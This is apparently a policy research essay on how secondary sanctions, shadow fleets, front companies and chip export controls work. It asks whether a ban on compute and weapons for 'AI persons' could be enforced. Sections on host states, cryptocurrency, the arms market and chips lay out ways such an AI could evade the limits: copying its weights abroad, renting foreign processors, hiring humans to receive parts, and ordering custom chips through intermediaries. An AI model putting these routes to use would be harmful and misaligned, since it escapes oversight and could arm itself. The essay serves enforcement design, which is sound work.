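The Chinese figures come from The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin's Boasts, US Sanctions Threat Cuts Vital Chinese Exports to Russia* (2024), bne IntelliNews and OSW. The Turkish figures come from Mind's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, which relays the Financial Times, and from Economichna Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024). OSW reports a smaller fall for Turkey, about 20 percent over seven months. The evidence for the Emirates is mainly a statement by Wally Adeyemo, then deputy Treasury secretary, who was describing his own department's policy. He told Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, in *Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*, that money moving between Russia and the Emirates, Turkey and Kazakhstan had declined.

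These figures all compare one year with the year before, so they cannot separate the effect of the order from that of other changes. For instance, the rouble was worth about a fifth less in dollars in early 2024 than in early 2023, which would have reduced Russian imports anyway. The order still seems likely to explain much of the fall, because the fall came just as banks began refusing payments, and bankers and traders gave the threat as their reason.

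Turkish exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Russia and its neighbours fell by 40 percent in the first quarter, to $93 million. This is the most relevant figure for a ban on particular goods. The total includes exports to Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Georgia, so Turkish exporters had not simply rerouted the goods through those countries. OSW also thinks the order may have reduced Chinese sales of sensitive goods such as lathes and excavators, even though China's total exports recovered.

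Over a longer period, the goods mostly reached Russia by other routes. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* tracks sensitive exports from 2022 onwards and finds that Turkey's shipments fell through 2023 and 2024 while India's rose. The falls only loosely matched the dates of particular sanctions. Russia's total imports of these goods had largely recovered within about a year of the invasion, mainly thanks to China and Hong Kong, although Russia paid more and got less of the best Western technology. The Bank of Finland paper *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* supports the basic logic of the threat. In its model, tightening export bans alone makes smuggling through neutral countries more profitable, and adding secondary sanctions makes it less profitable.

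The threat also affected trade well beyond arms. The order did not target oil, but seven people told Reuters that it delayed some Turkish payments for Russian crude (Cyprus Mail, *Turkish-Russian trade hit by fresh US sanctions threat*, 2024). *Threat of Sanctions*, an econometric study of 2022 and 2023, estimates that fear of future sanctions reduced Russia's imports by about six weeks' worth, including goods that nobody ever sanctioned. This wider effect helped governments trying to hurt Russia, but it would be a serious problem for a government that wants AI persons to keep trading in ordinary markets.

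### Chinese refineries and ports

Since March 2025, OFAC has used the same threat against buyers of Iranian oil. It has listed five Chinese refineries, most of them small independents that traders call "teapots". In April 2026 it listed the largest of the five, Hengli's plant in Dalian, which can process about 400,000 barrels a day (AP's *US imposes sanctions on a China-based oil refinery and 40 shippers* (2026)). In October 2025 OFAC listed an oil terminal at Rizhao, half owned by a subsidiary of the state oil company Sinopec, and Sinopec diverted tankers to other ports. Holland & Knight's *New Cuba Sanctions, OFAC Targets Iranian Shadow Banking And Chinese Oil Terminal* (2026) describes another terminal listing in spring 2026.

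The listings have inconvenienced the refiners more than they have stopped them. Those listed in 2025 had trouble receiving crude and had to sell their products under other names, and some larger independents stopped buying from Iran (AsiaOne's *US imposes sanctions on Chinese teapot refinery for buying Iranian oil*). But China still took more than 80 percent of the oil Iran shipped in 2025. Figures for 2026 will be hard to interpret, because the United States was at war with Iran and had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz.

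The threat of secondary sanctions can change who buys a good without stopping its sale. In October 2025, OFAC sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. China's state oil companies suspended purchases at first, but China kept buying large amounts of Russian oil. The Atlantic Council's *Energy Sanctions Dashboard* suggests that smaller refiners took over the purchases to protect the large ones.

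### Counter-measures and very large banks

Other governments have tried to forbid their companies to comply with secondary sanctions. The European Union passed its Blocking Statute in 1996, after Congress extended the American embargo on Cuba to foreign firms. The statute forbids Europeans to comply with listed American laws and lets them sue for damages those laws cause. The EU added the American sanctions on Iran to the list in 2018, when President Trump reimposed them, but the French oil company Total still left Iran that summer. France, Germany and Britain then set up INSTEX, a company meant to settle trade with Iran without dollars. According to CSIS, it completed its first transaction in March 2020, handled only a few more and closed in 2023.

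China used its own blocking rules for the first time on 2 May 2026. The Ministry of Commerce forbade anyone in China, including subsidiaries of foreign companies, to comply with the sanctions on the five refineries (Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026)). A company can ask for an exemption if complying with the order would cause it exceptional hardship, according to Fortune (2026). Regulations China issued in April go further, with penalties that include fines, restrictions on receiving data from abroad and bans on leaving the country (Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*).

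A blocking law penalizes firms for dropping a sanctioned customer. If *F* is the penalty a firm expects at home, the firm will drop the customer only if *p* × *L* is greater than *G* + *F*. The European statute failed over Iran because *F* was small compared with the value of access to the American market. China can make *F* much larger, since it can detain a bank's staff or close its branches.

Payment in yuan reduces *L*, but among the emerging-market banks in Matvos and Neiman's data that listed correspondents, only 34 percent had one for yuan, compared with 90 percent for dollars. Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share of the shortest payment routes rose by only about one percentage point between 2021 and 2025. The yuan therefore helps those already under sanctions much more than it draws others away from the dollar.

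A government can also let one small bank take the punishment for handling sanctioned payments. Koning (2024) calls this kind of bank "sacrificial" and gives the example of the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank. In 2011 the United States threatened banks that handled Iranian payments. Kunlun kept handling them, and the United States cut it off the next year. Because it had little American business to lose, it could specialise in customers that other banks refused.

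Very large banks are protected by their size. If OFAC cut off one of China's biggest banks, many American companies could not pay their Chinese factories, as Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?* explains. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote to two Chinese banks, threatening sanctions if he could prove that Iranian money was passing through their accounts. The big banks have mostly complied with American sanctions anyway, because even a small chance of losing access to dollars would outweigh their profits from Iran or Russia. If one of them stopped complying, the Treasury might not dare to punish it.

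### A state that welcomes AI persons

Suppose the United States limits how much compute an AI person may acquire and another country sets no limit. No country has offered to host AI persons, but one might want them as taxpayers, inventors and buyers of electricity. LoPucki expected American states to compete for the registration fees of companies run by software, and countries could do the same. One willing host could seriously weaken the American limit, because an AI person could move there by copying its weights. It might not need to move, since it could run its business in Ohio and rent the extra processors abroad.

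IEEPA's foreign-threat and foreign-interest requirements, which are an obstacle at home, would probably be easy to meet for suppliers abroad. The president could threaten them with the loss of dollars, American chips or American customers. How much each threat mattered would depend on the supplier:

| | Loss of dollars | Loss of American chips | Loss of the American market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global cloud provider** | Severe | Severe | Severe |
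| **Local provider that serves mainly AI persons** | Small | Severe, but slow | None |
| **Chip reseller** | Moderate | Fatal to the firm, though its owner can start another | Small |
| **Arms maker with American customers** | Severe | Small | Severe |
| **Arms dealer already under sanctions** | None | None | None |

A global cloud provider is easy to deter. If it earned $50 million a year from AI persons over the limit and $2 billion from business that depended on the United States, it should turn them away once the chance of losing that business passed 2.5 percent. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of shipments to Russia, supports this reasoning. Among firms in neutral countries, those that sold more to the sanctioning countries complied more, and local firms complied less.

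The local provider resembles the Bank of Kunlun. It could take payment in its own currency and do without American customers, so only a threat to its chip supply would matter to it. Most of the best AI processors are American designs, and American export rules can still apply to a chip once it is abroad. But the provider would keep the chips it already had. If it owned 50,000 processors of evenly mixed ages, each lasting five years, it would lose 10,000 a year and still have 30,000 after two years. Cutting off its supply would therefore work best before the data centre was full, and would hardly work at all if the provider could buy enough Chinese chips.

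A chip reseller depends even more on supply, but its owner can set up a new company for almost nothing. Listing resellers one at a time would probably repeat what happened with Turkey and India. The distributor that supplies them is the better target because it has a contract with the manufacturer that it cannot easily replace.

Arms dealers vary most in how much secondary sanctions could affect them. A missile maker that sells to the Pentagon would refuse to sell to an AI person even without a threat. A North Korean exporter is already cut off from everything the United States could take away, so only the banks, insurers and shipping companies that help it might have something to lose. Threats against governments in the arms trade have a mixed record. The United States sanctioned Turkey's arms-buying agency in 2020 for acquiring a Russian air-defence missile system, and Turkey kept the system.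 The United States did not sanction India for buying the same one.

Washington could also threaten the host country's whole economy. In February 2026 President Trump signed an order that threatened tariffs of, for example, 25 percent on goods from any country that bought from Iran (The National, *Trump tariffs on Iran would hit Iraq hardest*, 2026). Since the ruling in *Learning Resources* two weeks later, a president would need a statute other than IEEPA to impose such tariffs on a country that hosts AI persons. The host could bargain, as China did over the Affiliates Rule.

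Any legal protection for sellers who check the register should cover foreign sellers too, or cautious providers abroad would refuse to sell to any AI person. Even with that protection, a hostile host country could make it illegal for a provider to report an AI person's purchases abroad. One of China's April regulations similarly restricts the gathering of information about Chinese supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*.

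### Payment in cryptocurrency

If an AI person pays a foreign provider in cryptocurrency, no New York bank handles the payment, so the provider has not committed BNP Paribas's offense. There is also no correspondent bank that could drop the customer. The United States can still list the provider, because secondary sanctions apply to the deal however the customer pays. The main difference is that investigators lose the bank records that would help prove the deal took place.

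The provider also has to pay its electricity company and its staff, who will probably want ordinary money, so it must sell its cryptocurrency somewhere. The exchange that buys it may need a bank with a correspondent in New York. Some cryptocurrencies, though not Bitcoin, also have an issuer that can freeze holdings. In March 2025 Tether, a foreign company that issues the most widely used dollar-linked token, froze about $28 million held by Garantex, a Russian exchange on the SDN List.

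This pressure would weaken if AI persons sold useful work to the same people who supplied them. A provider could spend its tokens on software from AI persons, and the power company could spend them on engineering advice. If fewer people needed to exchange tokens for dollars, the United States would have less leverage from threatening exchanges. It would then have to rely on the provider's need for new chips.

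### When the threat would work

A threat of secondary sanctions would probably keep compute from AI persons in a host state if four conditions held:

1. Suppliers would lose more from the punishment, multiplied by its likelihood, than they would gain from the sale and from avoiding penalties at home.
2. The United States could find out who was using the processors.
3. Suppliers believed that it would carry out the threat.
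4. No supplier with little to lose could provide as much compute as those that refused.

A small host that imported American chips for two or three large data centres might meet all of these conditions. The buildings would be easy to find because they use so much electricity, but finding out who rented the processors would take an inspector or an informant. The host could choose one provider to do the prohibited business and take the sanctions, but that provider would need tens of thousands of chips, which are much harder to replace than the Bank of Kunlun's payment links. This gives sanctions on compute an advantage over financial sanctions. Small arms orders would be harder to stop because so many dealers could fill them.

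China would meet few of these conditions. It makes its own AI chips and weapons, it can punish companies that comply with American sanctions, and the United States is reluctant to cut off its banks. If China chose to host AI persons, American threats might deter its most international cloud companies and leave the business to those that operate mainly at home, much as the oil trade passed to smaller refiners. The United States would need China to agree to a limit of its own to keep compute from AI persons there.

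## Front companies, ship-to-ship transfers and the supply of weapons

Secondary sanctions can deter a supplier only if it knows or suspects that its customer is under sanctions, so people who evade sanctions try to keep suppliers from finding out. Some hide the buyer behind a front company, which makes the purchase in its own name. Others hide the delivery, for example by pumping oil from one ship to another at sea. North Korea's fuel trade, which United Nations investigators documented for years, relies on both methods.

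### A cargo of oil from Taiwan

UN resolutions let North Korea import 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year, require governments to report their deliveries, and forbid transfers at sea with North Korean ships. Until 2024, a panel of experts working for the Security Council investigated violations. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) followed one cargo most of the way to North Korea:

1. On about 19 January 2023, a supplier ship loaded oil at Mailiao, a port in Taiwan.
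2. Two days later, it transferred 4,100 tons, worth about $4 million, to the tanker Ever Glory, which then waited near the port of Kaohsiung for almost four weeks.
3. On 17 February, Ever Glory sailed south and came alongside a tanker broadcasting the name Shunli. Shipbreakers had scrapped the real Shunli in 2021. This ship was Diamond 8, which had joined the North Korean fleet the same year.
4. Diamond 8 called at Sansha Bay on the Chinese coast, sailed north, and reached North Korean waters on about 13 March.

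At the UN's conversion rate, the cargo came to about 32,700 barrels, or 6.5 percent of a year's allowance.

The false name was possible because a ship's own crew reports its identity. Large commercial ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their name, position and identifying numbers, but the crew can enter another ship's details or switch the transponder off.

Tankers like Diamond 8 usually stop short of port and meet a North Korean tanker, which takes the fuel ashore. The Panel had better evidence of this step for a second cargo, which left the same supplier ship a few weeks later. The tanker Midas transferred that oil to another tanker, Shundlli, in the Taiwan Strait. Shundlli's reported destination was Dalian, China, but it turned towards North Korea and stopped transmitting on about 21 March. One government told the Panel that Shundlli had then presumably transferred 1,800 tons to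 a North Korean tanker, which was not transmitting either. Satellite images from another government showed 25 North Korean tankers making 46 deliveries to Nampo, the country's main western port, and other oil terminals in the first four months of 2023.

Several companies stood between the seller and North Korea. Success Regent, a trader in Kaohsiung, sold the first cargo to a firm called Full Victory. A third company, Kindom Honor, owned Ever Glory. Success Regent told the Panel that it had checked Ever Glory in January. But it did not ask Full Victory for its customers' contracts until May, more than three months after the sale, and waited until July for a reply.

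Kindom Honor first said that its ship had been carrying diesel from the Philippines, then withdrew the claim. It said its captain had not recorded the receiving ship's identity because it was dark, and that nobody had suspected a North Korean connection because nobody on board spoke Korean. It also denied that Ever Glory had met a ship called Shunli, although a video on social media showed the two side by side. The owner of Midas said it had no messages to show the Panel because its broker did not know how to use a smartphone. Both owners said the buyers had paid in cash through underground banks.

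Some of these answers are hard to believe. But the first seller in such a chain may not know who the final buyer is, because the cargo reaches that buyer only after two ship-to-ship transfers. A firm that sells processors or missile parts can also miss the final buyer if it checks only its own customer.

A ship can also change its appearance. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) describes how the tanker New Konk broadcast the number of another ship in the North Korean fleet, went into a Chinese shipyard with a red deck and came out with a green one. In April 2023, its transponder showed it off southern China while a satellite photographed it in Sansha Bay. OFAC recognises renamed ships by a hull number that is supposed to stay visible for life, but owners can paint over it. The News Minute's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, a shorter version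 of the article, adds that a false identity also protects ports, which can say they did not know which ship they were serving.

Governments sometimes seize ships used to evade sanctions. In 2021, American prosecutors charged a Singaporean, Kwek Kee Seng, over a tanker called Courageous. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Seizes Oil Tanker Used to Violate U.S. and U.N. Sanctions*, the ship stopped broadcasting its location for four months in 2019, transferred more than $1.5 million worth of oil to a North Korean vessel and sailed to Nampo, North Korea. Kwek and his partners allegedly used front companies to buy the ship and the oil, and paid in dollars. The Department later explained that the money passed through American banks that did not know what it was for. This brought the case within American law. Cambodia seized the tanker and the United States took ownership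 of it, but Kwek remained at large.

### Fuel imports and the end of the UN Panel

Available estimates suggest that North Korea has far exceeded its fuel allowance, and by more in recent years. *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* (Global Trade Review, 2023) reports figures for 2022 that 52 governments submitted to the UN. *North Korea supplied Russia with 9 mn rounds of ammunition* (Euromaidan Press) gives a figure for Russian fuel deliveries in 2024. The highest estimate, for 2025, comes from South Korea's intelligence service through an opposition lawmaker and appears in *North Korea continues UN sanction violation, coal exports reach 1.5 million tons* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026).

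| Period | Estimated imports of refined petroleum |
|---|---|
| **January to August 2022** | Nearly 800,000 barrels |
| **January to April 2023** | About 520,000 to 780,000 barrels |
| **March to October 2024** | More than 1 million barrels from Russia alone |
| **2025** | More than 3.5 million barrels |

The lower figure for 2023 assumes the tankers were 60 percent full, and the higher figure assumes 90 percent. Governments had declared only 157,863 barrels for those months. Two members of the Panel objected that such figures were estimates and might include some of the declared deliveries, but subtracting every declared barrel from the higher figure would still leave more than 600,000.

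The cap probably reduced imports for a time. The United States estimated that North Korea imported about 4.5 million barrels in 2016, before the cap. If that figure and the one for 2025 are roughly right, imports fell sharply and then recovered to more than three-quarters of their 2016 level within eight years of the cap.

Russia once supported the sanctions but helped to undo them in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of the Panel, whose mandate expired on 30 April. The Panel had by then started investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October to continue the work. It has published three reports, on military cooperation with Russia, on cyber activity and on North Koreans working abroad. The team warned 35 countries of the findings in the last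 of these, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), before publication and printed their substantive replies.

The new team can publish evidence, but it has no mandate from the Security Council. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to give the team's findings less weight for that reason. The Council's sanctions committee on North Korea still had no chair in August 2026, because members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees.

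*North Korean illicit coal exports rising due to lax sanctions monitoring* (Sokolin, 2026) reports on a human rights group in Seoul that counted ships at the five main North Korean ports and found 783 in 2019 but 3,756 in 2025. The group links the increase to the loss of the Panel. But closer ties with Russia and China would have increased traffic anyway, and not every ship carries forbidden goods. Individual governments can still act without the Panel. *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (Kim, 2026) reports that Washington has been pressing Cambodia to enforce the sanctions.

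If several countries agreed to keep weapons and compute from AI persons, they would need inspectors too. A government that later decided to host or arm AI persons should not be able to abolish the inspectors with a single vote.

### Tankers for Russian and Iranian oil

Russia and Iran use similar methods on a much larger scale. *How Iran, China, and Russia Use the Shadow Fleet* (Joja, 2026) estimates that crude oil under American and allied sanctions takes up about 18 percent of the world's tanker capacity but makes up only 6 or 7 percent of crude flows. Detours and waiting probably explain part of the gap, because they keep a ship busy for longer on each cargo.

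KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, reported in *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026) that 862 tankers without links to Western shipping services had carried Russian oil since the start of 2023, 695 of them since May 2025. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service puts the fleet at more than 1,100, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine tracks 1100+ tankers in Russia’s shadow fleet*. United Against Nuclear Iran, an American advocacy group, had identified around 500 foreign tankers carrying Iranian oil by 2025. Some ships have carried both countries' oil, so the Russian and Iranian totals can't simply be added.

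Western governments have sanctioned 583 of the 862 tankers. At first, an American listing often idled a ship. Most of the roughly 40 tankers that OFAC listed over Russian oil between October 2023 and early 2024 stopped loading it for months, according to ship-tracking data published by Bloomberg.

The effect now looks weaker. KSE Institute's figures imply that between 140 and 199 of the 227 tankers on the American list carried Russian oil in the year to May 2026. OFAC had listed most of those ships by January 2025, so many must have kept carrying Russian oil after they were listed. They may have carried less, since a tanker that moved one cargo counts the same as one that moved ten.

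Transfers at sea help sanctioned ships keep working. The Maritime Executive's *Sanctions Have Not Slowed the Growth of the Shadow Fleet* describes sanctioned tankers near Singapore passing their oil to unsanctioned ones, which take it into Chinese ports. North Korea also uses these transfers. The UN and the United States sanctioned the tankers Nam San 8 and Chon Ma San in 2018, yet VOA's *Two UN-sanctioned North Korean tankers spotted repeatedly off China* shows them still sailing years later. They avoid foreign ports because they are banned from them.

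Listing has had more effect on the ships' registration. A ship needs a country's flag to sail lawfully, and KSE Institute (2026) finds that many listed tankers lost theirs after Western diplomats approached the countries that had registered them. A ship without a valid flag is legally much easier to stop. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* explains that Russia, with fewer flags available, has been moving tankers to its own registry. By early 2026, almost a quarter of the fleet flew the Russian flag. Braw's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* reports that France, India and the countries around the Baltic Sea have detained more tankers this year than before, and that Russian warships have begun escorting some tankers.

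Many tankers on sanctions lists still find work, even though they are large enough for satellites to photograph. An agency could therefore hardly expect to stop parcels of electronics by listing the firms that send them.

### A front company in Brooklyn

Electronics sellers usually see a company name, a delivery address and a bank payment, and a front company can supply all three. In autumn 2023, prosecutors in New York charged three people with sending electronics to Russia through two Brooklyn companies, SH Brothers and SN Electronics.

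According to the prosecutors, Nikolay Goltsev, who lived in Montreal, took orders from Russian customers. He wrote to American manufacturers and distributors under names such as "Nick Stevens" and had the goods delivered to Brooklyn. From there, Salimdzhon Nasriddinov sent them to companies in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates, which forwarded them to Russia. Goltsev's wife, Kristina Puzyreva, handled much of the money. In about a year, SH Brothers made hundreds of shipments worth more than $7 million.

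The American sellers saw these as domestic sales to a New York business, so the Entity List would not have helped them. The manufacturers were no longer involved by the time anyone exported the goods.

Ukrainian forces had found parts of the same make and model in captured Russian drones, tanks, helicopters and missiles. This does not prove that those parts came through Brooklyn, since Russia had other suppliers. Goltsev and Puzyreva pleaded guilty, and judges sentenced Goltsev to 40 months in prison and Puzyreva to two years.

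In 2022 and 2023, the American agencies FinCEN and BIS published warning signs for such cases. They told banks to look closely at companies formed after the invasion of Ukraine that were buying sensitive electronics, at business addresses that were actually homes, and at customers who would not say who would use the goods. The first sign would work badly for AI persons. They and their companies would all be new, so a bank that treated newness as suspicious would suspect every one of them.

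### Foreign parts in captured weapons

Investigators learned how much these networks matter by taking weapons apart. In August 2022, James Byrne and colleagues at RUSI, a British defence think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline*, a study of 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, drones and radios. They found at least 450 different foreign components. American companies had designed or made most of them, and American export controls covered at least 80 types.

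Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined Iranian drones that Russia had fired at Ukraine. The parts carried the brands of more than 70 companies in 13 countries and territories. Companies based in the United States accounted for 82 percent of the parts, although Iran had been under American sanctions for decades.

The same organisation recorded more than 290 foreign electronic parts in a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. About three-quarters of them came from American companies. The newest part dated from March 2023, so within ten months North Korea had obtained it and built it into a missile, and Russia had fired the missile. UN sanctions had forbidden the whole trade since 2006. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia*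 (2025) cites this research and concludes that North Korea obtains such parts through third-party distributors.

Later counts are larger, partly because Ukraine has had more wreckage to examine. In January 2024, the KSE Institute and a group of sanctions experts analysed 2,797 foreign components from Russian weapons and traced 72 percent to American companies. In October 2025, President Zelensky said the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched in one night contained 102,785 foreign parts. That is about 187 per weapon, but his officials must have estimated the total from weapons they had examined before.

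A part's brand does not show who broke the law, or whether anyone did. An American company may have its chips made in Malaysia and sell them to a distributor in Germany, which sells them to a washing-machine factory. Some parts are old stock or counterfeits. But the newest date codes show that new supplies were still arriving long after governments banned them.

### Smaller volumes and higher prices

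The controls have raised Russia's costs without stopping its imports of these goods. In the same January 2024 study, the KSE Institute used customs records to estimate Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", the items governments most wanted to keep out of its weapons. These imports were about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Imports of a wider group of components that the military needs fell by nearly 30 percent. Customs records miss smuggled goods, so the real falls may have been smaller.

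Those figures measure spending, and Russia was getting less for its money. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024, the prices Chinese exporters charged for export-controlled goods rose by about 87 percent for Russian buyers and 9 percent for buyers elsewhere. Russia's spending on Chinese ball bearings, which tanks and many other machines need, rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so each bearing cost about twice as much (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02). Some of the increase might reflect a switch to better bearings, but sanctions are the likelier explanation because prices rose so much less for other buyers.

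A higher price for a part matters less when the part is a small share of the weapon's cost. Suppose a drone costs $40,000, including $4,000 for controlled parts. An 87 percent increase in the price of those parts adds $3,480, or less than 9 percent of the drone's price. A government at war will pay that, and a rich AI person probably would too.

The controls have therefore had the most effect on buyers that need large quantities. A government that wants 50,000 drones and has a fixed budget can buy several thousand fewer when prices rise, but the same increase would barely affect an AI person that wanted 50.

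### An AI person in the arms market

The ban on AI persons covers weapons, but a weapon may be a finished missile or parts that could be made into one. The two are sold in very different ways.

| | **Missiles and other heavy arms** | **Electronic parts** |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers** | A few manufacturers, governments and traffickers | Thousands of distributors |
| **Licence** | Needed for almost any lawful sale | Seldom needed within one country |
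| **Port** | Usually needed if the seller is abroad | A parcel service is enough |
| **Human hands** | Needed to move, store and fire the weapon | Needed to receive the parts and build the weapon |

Sanctions should work best on heavy arms. A missile manufacturer sells mostly to governments, and a licensing officer will ask which government is buying and where the missile will go, questions that a front company in Brooklyn cannot answer convincingly. Traffickers do not ask for papers, but they have reason to fear a buyer they have never met. In 2008, American agents posing as Colombian rebels caught the arms dealer Viktor Bout after he agreed to supply them with anti-aircraft missiles. An AI person could not meet a trafficker face to face, so it would have to deal remotely or send a human.

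Small arms are easier to get. US federal law does not require a background check when one private individual sells another a rifle in the same state. An AI person could pay people to buy rifles for it, though it would also need people to carry them. Anyone who buys a gun from a licensed dealer for a hidden owner commits a crime by lying on the purchase form, and prosecutors could use the same rule against people who buy for AI persons.

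Parts are much harder to control because almost all of them have civilian uses. A register that works for a thousand processors cannot work for the 187 foreign parts in a drone, many of which cost a few dollars and also go into cars and dishwashers. Even the finished weapon may start as an ordinary product, as in Ukraine, where both armies have turned civilian drones costing a few hundred dollars into bombs.

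The Brooklyn scheme gives some idea of how much of this work needs a human. Goltsev's job was mostly correspondence, which an AI person could do at least as well and under many more names. Puzyreva's job would be simpler for an AI person that could lawfully open bank accounts. But a human still had to receive Nasriddinov's boxes and send them on. In another case from the same court, Estonian officers stopped a man trying to cross into Russia with about 35 types of semiconductors and other components.

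An AI person could hire humans for such errands, or a warehouse company that repacks goods for a fee. They would not need to know what the parcels were for, so they would have little reason to refuse. But investigators could later question them and search the warehouse. Those searches would be more useful if the law required anyone handling sensitive goods for a hidden client to record who gave the instructions.

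Assembly is probably a better place to intervene than the sale of parts. Somebody has to put the drone together, test it and fit an explosive charge. In the United States, anyone who buys explosives needs a federal licence or permit, which an agency could refuse to AI persons and to companies they control. An AI person could steal explosives or bribe someone with a permit, but anyone it involved might report it. Building drones in large numbers also requires a factory. Russia builds its version of the Iranian drones at an industrial site in Tatarstan that is visible in satellite photographs and has been attacked by Ukraine more than once.

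The ban should therefore concentrate on things with few makers and few peaceful uses, such as warheads, rocket motors and military explosives, and exempt most electronics. An AI person could then buy parts to repair washing machines without having to prove that they were not for weapons. However, a patient AI person could still collect most of the parts for a few weapons. Better robots would weaken even this version of the ban, since an AI person that owned a workshop of them would need fewer human workers, who might reveal what it was building. Limiting purchases also would not stop an AI person from writing its own weapons, such as malicious software.

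These obstacles would matter little if a government supplied the weapons. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that North Korea has sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods since September 2023, along with at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. One member government puts the 2024 ammunition deliveries at up to 9 million rounds, in 49 shipments. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimates 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The two states had little need for front companies because they controlled the ports, the railways and the licences.

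In return, Russia sent fuel and air-defence equipment, and helped North Korea improve its missile guidance. An AI person could offer the same kind of engineering help to a government with weapons to spare.

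## Chips, rented computing power and diversion

Governments have a better chance of controlling advanced AI processors than cheap electronic parts, because the processors can cost $30,000 each and few companies make them. The United States restricts them mainly through export controls, which apply to particular items, whereas sanctions apply to particular persons. Once OFAC has blocked a shipping company, for example, Americans may not sell it goods of any kind. Under export controls, BIS describes a product by its technical performance, gives the description a number, and decides where the product may not go without a licence.

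In October 2022, BIS created two such classification numbers for AI hardware, one for high-performance chips and one for computers that contain them, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* explains. A chip covered by the rule then required the same licence whether it was going to a cancer researcher in Beijing or a Chinese missile factory.

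If a rule were based only on the item, sellers would not have to recognise AI persons, but it would restrict hospitals and universities just as much. A compute limit therefore needs to test the buyer's identity too. BIS has added such a test to its chip controls. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence even for chips delivered to its offices in other countries, a requirement BIS repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (Wise, 2026) calls this control "entity-based" and advises sellers to trace their customers' ultimate owners. A limit on AI persons could likewise combine tests of the item and the buyer. Sellers would have to check the buyer's identity only if the hardware exceeded a performance threshold, and the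 result would determine whether the sale could go ahead.

### From design to data centre

An advanced AI chip usually passes through five kinds of company:

1. A designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, works out the circuits.
2. A foundry, nearly always Taiwan's TSMC, prints them on silicon.
3. A packaging firm joins the processor to its memory chips.
4. A server maker, such as Dell or Super Micro, builds the processors into servers.
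5. A data centre installs the servers and uses them or rents them out.

The early steps are the easiest to watch because few companies can do them. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes. By contrast, a great many companies resell servers.

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor from 2022, in Taiwan. A factory in Malaysia might then build it into a server, so it can reach a customer without entering the United States. BIS still controls it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or in plants that depend on American equipment. TSMC's plants depend on such equipment, so sending an H100 from Taiwan to China requires a BIS licence. According to National Law Review, the chip stays under American control after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a board or server. Foreign products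 with only a little American content are often exempt, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this exemption does not apply if a reseller knows the chips are going to a data centre for a forbidden use.

A barred buyer may also use a front company to order chips directly from a foundry. In 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found silicon made by TSMC in an AI processor sold by Huawei. TSMC had not been allowed to supply Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

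BIS now tells foundries to presume that the most advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips unless the foundry knows enough about the designer or the chip to show otherwise. In November 2026 it removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain allied countries must now get individual approval. The change immediately disrupts business for designers in Israel that don't yet have approval.

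These checks would matter for AI persons because a capable one might design its own processor and pay a foundry to make it. A limit that covered only finished chips would not apply to that order. A foundry works with a designer for months and has few customers for its most advanced lines, so it can vet them much more thoroughly than a shop selling servers can. But an AI person could hire an established design firm to place the order.

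### Smuggled servers

Buying finished servers and diverting them is simpler than making chips. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a small computer reseller near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice announced three charges over servers he allegedly sent to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

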